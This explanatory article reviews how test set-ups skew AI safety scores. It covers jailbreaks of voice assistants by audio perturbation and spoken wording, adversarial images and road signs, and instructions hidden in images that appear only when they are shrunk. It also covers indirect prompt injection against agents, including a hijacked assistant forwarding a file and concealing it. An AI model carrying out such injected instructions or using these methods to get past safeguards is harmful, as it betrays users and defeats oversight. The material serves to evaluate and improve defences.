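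The number of layers in a pipeline is a poor guide to its strength. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards one at a time against attacks written in fluent language. Without any safeguard, 74% of the attacks succeeded. A guard model, a second model that checks for harmful content, cut that to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards left the rate within the margin of error of 74%. A pipeline with all seven might therefore get nearly all of its protection from the guard model.

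Testing components separately is useful for finding this out, but it can't show how they fail together. A 3% rate for one guard model against one kind of attacker also doesn't guarantee much against another kind. The best pipeline in the STACK experiment also relied on models that checked for harmful content.

### A space, a system message and other small details

Small choices in a test's set-up can change a robustness score as much as a new defence would. In *Position*, a critique of safety testing for language models, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) report attacking Llama 2, an older open-weight model, with an automated method that needs the model's weights. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and some tokens contain only white space. When the attack software handled one whitespace token incorrectly, its success rate fell by 28%.

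The model was no safer, since the only problem was a bug in the tester's software. Such bugs are hard to find because the stray space often disappears when the software turns tokens back into readable text. A developer also has little reason to look for a bug if the safety score is good.

Beyer and colleagues then ran the same attack on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, in six reasonable set-ups. Its success rate ranged from 71% to 85% in the five that included a system message, the standing instructions a chatbot reads before the user's first words. Removing the system message while keeping the other settings the same lowered the rate from 77% to 47%. Deployed chatbots usually have a system message, so testing without one would have made this model look considerably safer than it would be in use. Storing the model's weights at lower precision, which hosting companies often do to save money, lowered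 the rate from 77% to 71%.

Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. Some widely used attack programs produce prompts containing special control tokens, which a person can't send through a normal chat window. These attacks can succeed in the laboratory but not in use. Such a test skips the chat window, much as a clean voice test skips the telephone.

Results also depend on which judge grades the responses. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular automated judges on more than five million responses and found that they differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. Some judges also refuse to grade certain responses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the main judge declined to grade 240 of 8,003, and a second judge found that 167 of those 240 were harmful. Counting all 240 as safe would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 points for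 each defence.

Most datasets are also too small to settle close comparisons. If 75 of 150 attack prompts succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%. Small samples can still show large effects, as Beyer and colleagues accept, and the difference between 0% and 71% in the STACK experiment is much too large for sampling error to explain.

### From a safeguard's score to a safer deployment

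A company that builds a chatbot often rents a model from a provider and adds its own safeguard. If the finished chatbot blocks most dangerous requests in a test, that alone doesn't show that the company's safeguard works, because the provider may have blocked the requests first.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) studied AI assistants for biology, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. Two set-ups based on Anthropic's Claude Opus seemed to distinguish hazardous requests from similar harmless ones. When the researchers separated the layers, the provider's own blocking contributed 55.3 points to that ability, while the two added safeguards contributed −4.3 and 0.0. A company relying on such a safeguard would have been just as safe without it, and might have lost nearly all of its protection by moving it to a provider with weaker filters. The researchers did this breakdown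 after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison, but the difference is very large.

The set-ups also blocked many legitimate questions. In a follow-up with new tasks, they still blocked hazardous requests more often than harmless ones, but the upper confidence bounds on the share of harmless requests blocked were 51.8% and 40.9%, above the study's maximum of 20%. A biologist who can't get answers may switch to a tool with no safeguards, and the test wouldn't detect the switch.

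The study concludes that evaluators should test the "deployed access path", the full setup through which a user reaches the model, instead of a named safeguard. This seems right for any claim about a product. Testing a part separately is still useful when it would interfere with other tests. For example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests measuring account bans separately because testers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks.

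A test of the full path can still go out of date without anyone noticing, because providers update models, change filters and send requests to different versions. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examines the public documents of 13 companies, seven that develop models and six that host them. To connect a safety test with the current service, an outsider would need to know which version the developer tested, which version is answering now, and which changes would lead to a new test. None of the 13 companies published all of this consistently. MLCommons had a mild version of this problem: it had to drop two of the ten models it had chosen because its hosting company changed its catalogue shortly after they were selected.

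Some evaluators now report what an attack costs instead of how often it succeeds. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the research group behind the STACK experiment, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The estimates differed by a factor of more than 100. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for less than an estimated $14,000.

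A price is easier to relate to a threat model than a percentage. A bored teenager is unlikely to spend $14,000, but a criminal group might. The figure is only the amount up to which the testers found nothing, and like the difficulty ratings for face verification, it will fall if somebody publishes a cheaper method.

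## Voice assistants: harmful requests sent as files and played through the air

Many chatbots now accept speech, so audio can reach the model in two ways. A program can upload a recording through the developer's programming interface (API), or someone can speak or play audio near a microphone. This resembles the distinction between logical and physical access in voice biometrics, and it raises a similar question about whether an attack that works as a file still works after a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone have altered the sound.

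How a spoken request affects an assistant's reply depends partly on how the assistant handles sound. Some assistants use a speech recogniser to produce text for an ordinary language model, which receives only the recognised words. End-to-end models take in the sound itself, so noise and small changes to the waveform can also influence the reply.

### Attacks hidden in the sound

In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) attacked eight end-to-end models that anyone can download. Their attack alters a recording with a perturbation, a change computed to push the model towards a reply the attacker has chosen. Computing it requires full access to the model's internals.

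The team tested two attackers: a user who wants harmful help from their own assistant, and a bystander who plays a sound just after someone else has asked an ordinary question. In the main tests, the bystander only wanted the assistant to answer with a rude refusal. The team tried each prompt ten times and reported both the share of tries that worked and the share of prompts that worked at least once.

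For the over-the-air tests, a smart speaker played the attack in a 10 by 4 metre room, with noise from an air conditioner, a clock, traffic and people talking outside. An iPhone recorded it. In the bystander tests, a second loudspeaker played the user's question.

The bystander's attack on Qwen-Audio worked nearly every time as a file, but never in the room when the researchers had not accounted for echo. They then computed new perturbations using varied room impulse responses, the same kind of measurement that helped defenders train deepfake detectors for replayed speech. The new attack worked at least once on every question when the loudspeakers were a metre from the phone on opposite sides, and on 70% of questions when both were on the same side. The user's attack succeeded on 88% of harmful requests when played from two metres away and 87.5% when sent as a file.

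The team also tested the bystander's attack on all eight models at three distances. The table gives averages over the models.

| Route | Tries that worked (%) | Questions hijacked at least once in ten tries (%) | Range across models for the previous column (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound file | nearly 100 | nearly 100 | |
| 1 metre | 78 | 99 | 94–100 |
| 2 metres | 60 | 81 | 40–92 |
| 3 metres | 37 | 60 | 30–70 |

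The attack worked less often at greater distances, but at three metres it still worked more than a third of the time. Qwen-Audio was the hardest model to attack at two and three metres, so testing only that model would have made the attack look weaker than it was.

The general decline in success rate with distance is more believable than any single figure. For six of the eight models, the differences in success rate are identical at all three distances, to the percentage point, and real recordings would rarely produce such a regular pattern.

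The researchers recorded the played sound with a phone and gave the recording to the models, so they didn't test a smart speaker's own microphone and noise suppression. They also played only the undisguised attack over the air, in which a listener may hear the instruction to the assistant. They tested the versions disguised as music, sound effects or harmless speech only as files, so the study doesn't show that a hidden attack works across a room.

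### Why echo matters, and why words survive it

A perturbation works because a model responds to precise details of the waveform. Echo and playback equipment blur those details, much as they can weaken the traces of synthesis in a replayed deepfake, so the model no longer receives the waveform the attacker computed. Making the perturbation stronger doesn't solve this. The bystander's attack failed completely when the researchers didn't account for echo, even though they had set no limit on the perturbation's strength.

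An attacker who expects echo can look for a perturbation that works in many simulated rooms, not just on a clean file. That perturbation then has a fair chance of working in a room the attacker has never measured. The 0% result came from playing an attack made for files through a loudspeaker. A tester who ran only that test would have wrongly concluded that the room protects the assistant.

Compressing an attack's audio file is a poor substitute for playing it in a room. When sent as files, the bystander's attacks still worked more than 90% of the time after MP3 or AAC compression, or with added noise. These file tests may not have used exactly the same recordings as the room tests, but a perturbation that survives compression can evidently be disrupted by echo.

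An attack that depends on what somebody says is much less fragile than one that depends on a perturbation, because speech systems are supposed to understand people in echoey rooms. Chen and colleagues replayed two older attacks. One used spoken storytelling with no perturbation and worked about as well played in a room as sent as a file. The other relied on a perturbation, and its success rate fell to 0% in the room.

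Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *'From Prompt to Perturbation'*, tested an attack that works mainly through wording. The attacker has no inside knowledge of the system and improves the spoken request over several rounds based on the model's responses. The team used 21 harmful requests and tested the best version of each 25 times. For the over-the-air test, an iPhone played the recordings to a MacBook 1.5 metres away in a quiet room of about 20 square metres.

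| System | Success as a file (%) | Success over the air (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.7 | 75.2 |
| Whisper with Qwen2 | 83.4 | 78.5 |

Playing the requests through the air instead of sending them as files made little difference. The caption to the paper's chart gives slightly different over-the-air figures of 82.7%, 75.1% and 78.2%. The last system is a speech recogniser joined to a text model, so the attack didn't depend on an end-to-end design.

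The result can't be attributed to the wording alone, because the attack also varied background noise, speaking speed and simulated echo, so it was partly prepared for being played in a room. The team attributes much of the attack's success to combining new wording with noise. On GPT-4o, prompts without added sound effects succeeded 22.4% of the time, compared with 74.3% for prompts with noise. But the noisy prompts had also been through rounds of rewriting, and the others apparently had not, so it isn't clear how much the noise contributed.

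Wording attacks also have limits. Chen, Song and colleagues found that known text jailbreaks, read aloud by software, succeeded only 9.1% of the time on average against end-to-end models, compared with 42.7% when typed into text models. Many were too long. The spoken versions averaged between 41 and 136 seconds, while some models accept only about 30 seconds. Attackers can write shorter ones, though. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* and found that putting a request inside a story was effective and added little delay. For an attacker who can't see inside the model, this is probably more practical than a perturbation.

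### The user and the bystander

A user who attacks their own assistant controls the whole conversation, can retry as often as the service allows, and doesn't need to hide the attack. If the API accepts audio files, the user can also send the attack directly instead of playing it through the air. In that case, a test in which over-the-air attacks fail is little evidence that the assistant can resist this user.

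An attack is harder for a bystander to carry out, because the bystander doesn't know what the user will ask, and the user may hear the attack and stop it. But the model's safety training may protect less against it, because neither the user's question nor the attacker's instruction has to involve anything the model has learned to refuse.

Using attacks prepared on other models and sent as files, Chen, Song and colleagues never got GPT-4o-Audio to give a malicious user harmful help. But the bystander's attack succeeded at least once in ten tries on 13% to 34% of ordinary questions, depending on which model the team had used to prepare it. A rude sentence is easier to obtain than detailed harmful instructions. Still, a developer who tested only for malicious users would have recorded a perfect score and missed the model's vulnerability to bystanders.

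Llama Guard 3, a content filter from Meta, had the same weakness. It flagged at least 94% of the successful user attacks, but also at least half of the harmless exchanges in the user tests. It flagged none of the bystander attacks, because a rude refusal isn't dangerous content. To detect a hijacking, a tester has to check whether the assistant did what its user asked.

A television or radio broadcast could reach many assistants at once, but it couldn't wait for each user to finish a question or choose its distance from the microphone. The bystander tests allowed both, so their success rates probably overstate how well the same attack would work by broadcast. Google's *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* describes a voice model that is better at telling relevant speech from traffic or television. That may help against a broadcast, although filtering out ordinary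 television sound is different from resisting someone who wants the assistant to listen. The filtering also doesn't protect against users who speak the harmful request themselves.

Some attacks work only through a microphone. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) describes sound pitched too high for people to hear, which an ordinary device's microphone distorts into a signal that the model can interpret as speech. A test that feeds audio files directly to the model would leave out the distortion this attack depends on.

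### Tampered recordings and commercial agents

An attacker can also tamper with a recording that someone else later gives to their assistant, such as a meeting to transcribe or a song to identify. The attacker doesn't have to be in the room or play the sound through the air. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on 13 open models. They assumed an attacker who knows the model's internal workings but not what the user will ask. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour, including spreading false information and misusing tools.

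The team then sent tampered recordings to three commercial voice agents through their APIs, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. Attempts to make the agents misuse tools, for example by downloading a file or sending an email, succeeded 58% of the time on Microsoft's agent and 65% and 41% of the time on Mistral's. The 41% is for the larger Mistral model, which the team attacked with recordings made for the smaller one. All three rates cover only recordings that had already worked on an open model, and the team had a closely related model to practise on for each target.

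This is good evidence that releasing an open model can help attackers prepare to attack a commercial one. The researchers tested no phones or smart speakers, so this isn't evidence about attacks played through loudspeakers. They disguised the perturbation as natural echo, which makes it harder to hear but doesn't show that it would still work when played in a real room.

One open model sometimes asked its user to confirm before sending an email, which lowered the attack's success rate on that task to 59%. A confirmation step is an attractive defence because it doesn't depend on how the audio reaches the model. The team's best detector examines which parts of the input the model attends to. It detected 93% of tampered recordings, but only 69% when the attacker had adapted to it.

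### Agents that answer calls

Companies also use voice agents to answer customers' calls. In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) tested agents in simulated bank call centres, IT help desks and logistics offices. An automated attacker talked to the agents, adapted its tactics to their replies and played different roles, such as a disgruntled employee.

Letting agents query the customer database without reading the underlying records stopped the attacker from getting past identity checks or extracting private data. But the attacker could still persuade agents to exceed their authority, accept false instructions or waste resources. Open-weight models were more vulnerable than closed ones. These attacks use ordinary conversation, so there is little reason to expect a phone line to stop them.

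There seem to be no public tests that attack voice agents over real telephone lines. A traditional line would probably weaken many perturbations because it compresses audio and carries a narrow range of frequencies. But the caller's words would still get through, since the service depends on them. The line could also make honest callers harder to understand. The survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) points out that tests on clean audio or only in English can hide failures for other languages, accents and speakers.

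### Developers' own tests of spoken input

Developers often test voice models by converting written prompts into synthetic speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model avoided unsafe output in 95% of cases with text and 93% with speech made this way. This suggests that the model's learned refusals of typed requests mostly carried over to spoken ones. OpenAI acknowledges that synthetic speech may not capture background noise, intonation or people talking over one another.

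OpenAI also had people test voice mode in real time in its iPhone app, but its comparison of text and speech comes from the synthetic recordings. In a passage of the card reproduced by ConductAtlas, OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that poor audio, background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safety behaviour less robust. So echo can disrupt a carefully computed attack, but it can also make a model worse at refusing a plain request. A test that adds echo only to see whether perturbations survive would miss the second effect.

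Google's more recent documents don't establish how its voice products respond to attacks played aloud in a room. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Google DeepMind (2026) converted a benchmark's text prompts into audio. The August model card for Gemini 3.5 Audio (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists automated tests, human evaluations and safety reviews, but its assessment of the most severe risks relies on tests of two other models in the Gemini 3 series. Those tests may be reasonable for judging the underlying model's knowledge, but they can't show how the voice product behaves when someone plays an attack near its microphone.

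The commercial models in the 1.5-metre test are now old. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live powers the live mode of Google's Gemini app, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet*, and OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026. The over-the-air success rates therefore can't be used as estimates for the newer assistants. The open models are older too, but people who have downloaded them can keep using them. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes classifiers that can halt a harmful conversation with GPT-Realtime-2, but it gives no success rates for spoken attacks, whether sent as files or played through the air.

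## Images and screenshots: when resizing, compression or a camera changes the result

Images, like sound, can reach a model as a file or through a sensor. A car detects road signs through a camera behind the windscreen, while a chatbot often receives a photo or screenshot that an app has already shrunk and compressed. An attacker can add a perturbation to an image, as with a recording. Camera capture, resizing or compression may ruin the attack, leave it intact, or create one that nobody could see in the original file.

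### The road-sign dispute of 2017

By 2017, researchers had printed perturbed pictures, photographed them at close range with a phone and found that the photos still fooled image-recognition models. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, so a perturbation that works from one spot may fail a few metres further on.

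The team used three standard methods to compute perturbations for photos of stop signs, then printed plain and altered signs on A4 paper. They photographed the prints from two distances and ran the photos through YOLO, an object detector (a program that finds and labels objects in a scene). The table shows how often YOLO found the stop sign.

| Printed sign | From 0.5 metres (%) | From 1.5 metres (%) |
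|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65 | 28 |
| Altered, fast sign method | 57 | 29 |
| Altered, iterative method | 29 | 27 |
| Altered, L-BFGS method | 34 | 33 |

From half a metre, two of the three perturbations hid about half the signs that YOLO would otherwise have found. From 1.5 metres none of them made a difference, although YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance. The team also used perturbations with coarser patterns to attack a classifier, a simpler program that labels a picture without having to find anything in it. One kind of these worked better from further away.

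Lu and colleagues then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a webcam on the windscreen. YOLO labelled one of the altered signs a sports ball for two frames and got the rest right. The team argued that a car could ignore occasional mistakes by taking a majority vote over many frames.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reported that black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier give the attacker's chosen label in 100% of laboratory photos and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They ran two standard object detectors on the same photos and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

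In their reply, Lu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the test set-up. The testers had cropped each picture to the sign and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before the classifier received it. Lu and colleagues suspected that the crop was tight, which would remove most of the effect of distance and angle. An object detector has to find the sign itself and rarely frames it exactly. So although the 84.8% came from a test with a real car on a real road, part of the pipeline was still clean.

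### Attacks that plan for the camera

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker can prepare for changes of view. The older methods look for a perturbation that fools the model on one exact image. The new method, expectation over transformation, looks for one that works on average over many random changes, such as rotation, distance, lighting and camera noise. It chooses the altered picture x′ that maximises

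E[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t is a random change of view, and E is the average over those changes. P is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label y. The distance d measures how different the altered picture looks from the original x, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to hiding the difference.

In simulation, the team altered 1,000 flat images and tested each under 1,000 random changes. On average, the model gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. The team then 3D-printed two altered objects and took 100 photos of each from many viewpoints. The model labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photos and recognised it as a turtle in only two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 photos and recognised it as a baseball in ten. The turtle's result was close to the 83.4% average for simulated solid objects, while the baseball's was well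 below it.

The attacker in these tests had full access to the model, which was a classifier. The result therefore settled whether a perturbation can survive changes of view, but not whether it can fool an object detector. In December, three of the four sceptics answered that second question in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They described physical objects that fooled YOLO and another standard detector, though only with large changes to the picture.

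The July tests were accurate for perturbations designed without accounting for the camera, but they poorly predicted what attackers would do once they took it into account. Much the same happened later with sound played through the air. A perturbation generally has to be larger to survive a wider range of camera views. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) likewise notes that physical attacks typically need much larger changes than digital ones.

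### From one component to a whole car

An attack that works on an object detector may still fail on a car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, under real driving conditions. For several years, the few tests on commercial systems each covered a single car model.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested attacks on four car models from best-selling brands (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024). The attacker couldn't inspect the cars' software, so prepared each attack on public recognition models. Each attack tried to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

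The team's versions of the three attacks did about as well as the published ones, or better, on the original public models, so poor replication doesn't explain the gap. But the academic tests could also underestimate how vulnerable a particular car is. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, including an attack whose original paper had reported a success rate below 20%.

Wang and colleagues think the overall rate may be low mainly because a car that recognises a sign keeps the sign and its location in memory until it has driven past. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, while an attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once.

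Suppose a car has 20 separate chances to recognise a sign and remembers the sign after recognising it once. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time has a 0.9²⁰ chance, or about 12%, of hiding it all 20 times. An attack that makes a fake sign appear only 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ chance, or about 88%, of getting it into memory. Successive frames look alike, so the chances aren't independent, but a per-frame success rate still overstates the first attack and understates the second. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, some hiding attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the recognition model.

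The low rate in commercial cars applies to the attacks that existed then. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a newer attack that uses an image generator to design the altered sign. It succeeded 83.3% of the time on average in physical tests, and up to 97% of the time on the commercial systems in two top-selling cars. The 97% is the best result, not the average, but it is a strong reason not to assume that a production car is safe just because older attacks failed on it.

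An attacker might also target the camera instead of the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that is placed on the camera and changes what it sees. The attacker needs access to the car, but tests that alter only road signs would miss this attack.

### What happens to an uploaded picture

An uploaded picture may never pass through the attacker's or the tester's camera, but software still changes it before a model receives it. Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXRAY*, describe the steps in a typical phone app:

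- Colour conversion. The app extracts red, green and blue values from the camera's own format. Some models expect them in the reverse order.
- Resizing. The picture is rarely the size the model needs, so the app shrinks it. Some methods cause aliasing, in which fine detail turns into false patterns because the software samples too few points.
- Number conversion. The app turns whole-number colour values into the range the model expects. If the model expects −1 to 1 and gets 0 to 1, the picture looks washed out to it.
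- Orientation. The picture may arrive sideways, and many popular models handle that badly.

These mistakes make the model less accurate without producing an error message. Correcting deployment faults, including some in the model's own software, improved accuracy by up to 30%. A safety test on correctly prepared files would miss such a fault in a product's image filter.

Some online services also run text recognition on the picture and pass the words to a filter or to the model. Some apply JPEG compression, which discards fine detail much as audio codecs do, so one might expect it to stop perturbations.

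### The same compression, two different results

In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked models that look at a screenshot and decide where to click. These models write the click's position as coordinates. Changing the first digit of a three-digit coordinate can move the click across the screen, so the attack concentrates on the digits that move it furthest. The attacker has full access to the model and can slightly alter every pixel of the screenshot. An "untargeted" attack succeeds if the click misses the right button, and a "targeted" one succeeds if the click lands on an element the attacker chose.

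Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, studied an attack that makes image filters reject harmless pictures. The attacker posts altered photos online, and the service blocks people who use them in ordinary requests. The attacker has full access to the filter but doesn't know what text will accompany the picture.

Both teams then applied JPEG compression at quality 75, which the attacker did not know about in advance. The table shows the success rates of MissClick's untargeted attack on two models, OS-Atlas and UGround, and of attacks meant to cause false alarms in the filter Llama Guard 3 Vision.

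| Processing before the model | Wrong clicks, OS-Atlas (%) | Wrong clicks, UGround (%) | False alarms, image filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| JPEG compression | 19.6 | 16.8 | 71.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 20.9 | 13.1 | 67.0 |
| Average smoothing | not tested | not tested | 61.4 |

Compression stopped most of the wrong clicks but few of the false alarms. It reduced the success rate of MissClick's targeted attack even more, from 44.9% to 4.6% on OS-Atlas and from 62.7% to 3.8% on UGround.

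The strength of the perturbation can't explain the difference, because MissClick allowed each pixel to change by twice as much as the filter attack did. A more likely reason is that the attacks have different goals. A targeted click requires particular digits, and a small disturbance can change them. The filter attack pushes the picture towards features that many unsafe images share, and it has to work with whatever the user types. Shi and colleagues conclude that its effect doesn't depend only on fragile fine detail. However, nobody has run both attacks on the same model, so part of the difference may come from the models.

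For an agent whose software compresses screenshots, a clean test of MissClick would overstate the danger from this attacker by a factor of almost four. Some of the mistakes in the remaining 19.6% have nothing to do with the attack. Compression alone lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on unaltered screenshots from 84.2% to 79.3%, so the model must have failed at least 5.8% of the tasks it had previously got right. Users would also face this loss of accuracy if a developer added compression as a defence.

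Ran and Zhao warn that the result doesn't show protection against an adaptive attacker, who could include compression among the random changes in Athalye's method.

The access each attacker needs may matter more than the compression. An agent's own software normally takes its screenshots, so someone who can alter every pixel has probably already broken into that software and has easier ways to cause harm. The filter attack is more plausible, since anyone can post a photo. But its success rate is only 0.7% to 3.7% on filters other than the one the attacker prepared for, so it mainly threatens services that use a filter whose weights are public. Photos on social media may also go through several rounds of resizing and compression, and the study tested only one step at a time.

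### Text that is hard to read

Lower image quality can also help the attacker. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to harmful requests sent as pictures of text. This matters in practice because some new systems turn long documents into compact images to reduce computation.

The team took harmful requests from three public collections, rewrote them with a published role-play jailbreak and kept 770. They rendered each one as an image at nine resolutions, from unreadable to sharp, making 6,930 images. Three language models judged the responses, and a person decided the 4.1% of cases where they disagreed. The attacker needs no access to the target model's internals.

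All ten models in the main comparison gave more unsafe answers to requests shown as pictures, at each model's worst resolution, than to the same requests as typed text. The table shows six of them, with the share of characters each model transcribed correctly at that resolution.

| Model | Unsafe answers, typed text (%) | Unsafe answers, worst resolution (%) | Characters read correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
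| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 42.9 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7 | 32.5 | 84.9 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 17.3 | 47.1 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 36.7 | 86.2 | 95.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5 | 57.5 | 98.1 |
| Intern-S1 | 90.8 | 95.0 | 91.1 |

Picking the worst of nine resolutions makes the attack look slightly more effective than it is, but with 770 requests, a rise from 0% to 42.9% is too large to be due to chance. The models date from 2025, so current models may have different rates.

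The unsafe answers come from poor image quality rather than from the use of images. On sharp images, Doubao gave unsafe answers only 4.7% of the time, a tenth of its worst rate and well below its rate for typed text. On unreadable images the rate was close to zero, because the model couldn't make out the request. A tester who tried only very good and very bad images would miss the problem in between.

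Most of the effect in the table comes from combining the jailbreak wording with a degraded picture. Without that wording, Doubao's unsafe rate still rose from 3.5% on sharp pictures to 9.2% on degraded ones, and a larger Qwen3-VL model's rose from 3.1% to 11.7%.

Song and colleagues suggest that deciphering degraded text leaves the model less capacity for checking whether the text is harmful. They found that signs of harmfulness appeared later in the model's internal processing when the picture was degraded. Adding blank margins to make a degraded picture as large as a sharp one didn't restore the refusals, so the number of image tokens isn't the reason. A simpler explanation is that safety training included few blurry pictures of text. The team argues against this because the model's internal representations of degraded and sharp pictures overlap, but that is fairly weak evidence, since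 a model can represent two pictures similarly and still refuse only one.

The defence works whichever explanation is right. The team told the models to transcribe the text, judge whether the transcript was harmful and only then respond. This cut the larger Qwen3-VL model's unsafe rate from 67.4% to about 4%. It caused no false refusals on 300 harmless document questions, but it doubled the average length of the output.

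A filter that checks a transcript of the image works only if the transcript is accurate enough. An ordinary text-recognition program got only 67.7% of the characters right on the degraded pictures, fewer than any model in the table. A service that used such a program for its filter could end up checking garbled text while the model read the real text.

Testers can vary the quality of a picture without changing the instruction in it. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) contains 1,200 pictures of harmful instructions, each paired with a harmless counterpart to detect indiscriminate refusals. Every picture also has five altered but readable versions, such as a rotated one and one with smaller type.

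### Instructions that appear when software shrinks a picture

Resizing can also reveal an instruction that nobody could see in the original image. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, August 2025) showed that an attacker can prepare a large picture that looks harmless to the user but displays written instructions once software shrinks it.

The cause is aliasing, the false patterns that can appear when an image is shrunk. Software calculates each pixel of the smaller image from a few pixels of the larger one, so somebody who knows the method can predict which patterns will appear. The model then receives instructions that the user has never seen. The researchers demonstrated this on several products, including Google's Gemini web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, an AI agent service. An image also made Gemini CLI, Google's command-line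 assistant, send the user's calendar data to an attacker, in a set-up that approved all tool use without asking the user.

Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so its disclosure is evidence that the attack is possible in real products, but not of how reliably it works. A test that sent the full-size picture straight to a model would have missed the attack, because the instructions are readable only in the smaller copy. The attack resembles the one in which a microphone turns inaudible sound into speech. A follow-up talk at Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extends the concern to other steps that prepare inputs for a model, including changes to audio.

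Switching to a different shrinking method won't reliably stop the attack, which can be adapted to many of them. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a product must change a picture, the company says it should show the user exactly what the model will receive. It puts more weight on preventing text in a picture from triggering a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. That priority seems right, because some users won't look at the preview.

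## AI agents: instructions that arrive in web pages, emails and tool results

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web, sending email, editing files or clicking buttons. To be useful, it has to read a lot of material that its user didn't write, and attackers can put instructions in that material. They can write the instructions as plain sentences in a web page, an email or a product review, or hide them in a picture so that they become readable only after software shrinks it. Researchers call this "indirect" prompt injection to distinguish it from attacks that a user types into the chat.

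### A calendar invitation

Priya asks her AI assistant what she has on Thursday. The assistant can read her calendar, open her files and send email. One entry is an invitation from a stranger, and its description includes a request that any assistant reading it forward the file "Budget draft" to the organiser. The assistant should list Thursday's meetings and perhaps mention the odd invitation. If it is hijacked, it sends the file, then lists the meetings without telling Priya what it sent.

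Priya is honest, and she might well want to forward a file on another day. The request is wrong only because it came from a stranger, and the model has no reliable way to tell who wrote it. The developer's instructions, Priya's question and the invitation reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the parts and train the model to respect the labels, but the labels are text too, so an attacker can imitate them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked models trained to resist injection. Their automated attacker succeeded mostly by writing text that passed for the developer's instructions.

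A test of harmful user requests doesn't measure this problem.

| | Harmful user request | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the attack | The user | A third party |
| What the attacker wants | Help that the model should refuse to anyone | An action that this user didn't ask for |
| When the attack succeeds | The reply contains harmful help | The agent takes the action |
| What the model should do | Refuse | Finish the user's task and ignore the instruction |

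A model could refuse every dangerous request in a jailbreak benchmark and still forward Priya's file, because nothing in the file is dangerous. A content filter can miss the hijacking for the same reason, as Meta's did with the bystander attacks on voice assistants. Refusing to answer, which gets full credit in a jailbreak test, would leave Priya without her list of meetings.

Greshake and colleagues described this kind of attack systematically in 2023. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) summarises their work as showing that an attacker can override an application's instructions by placing text where the application will retrieve it, without interacting with the user. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, puts an agent in a simulated workplace, travel service, Slack workspace or bank, and pairs a task from the user with a second task that an attacker has planted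 in the data. Software checks which of the two tasks the agent completed.

### Defences that passed a fixed test

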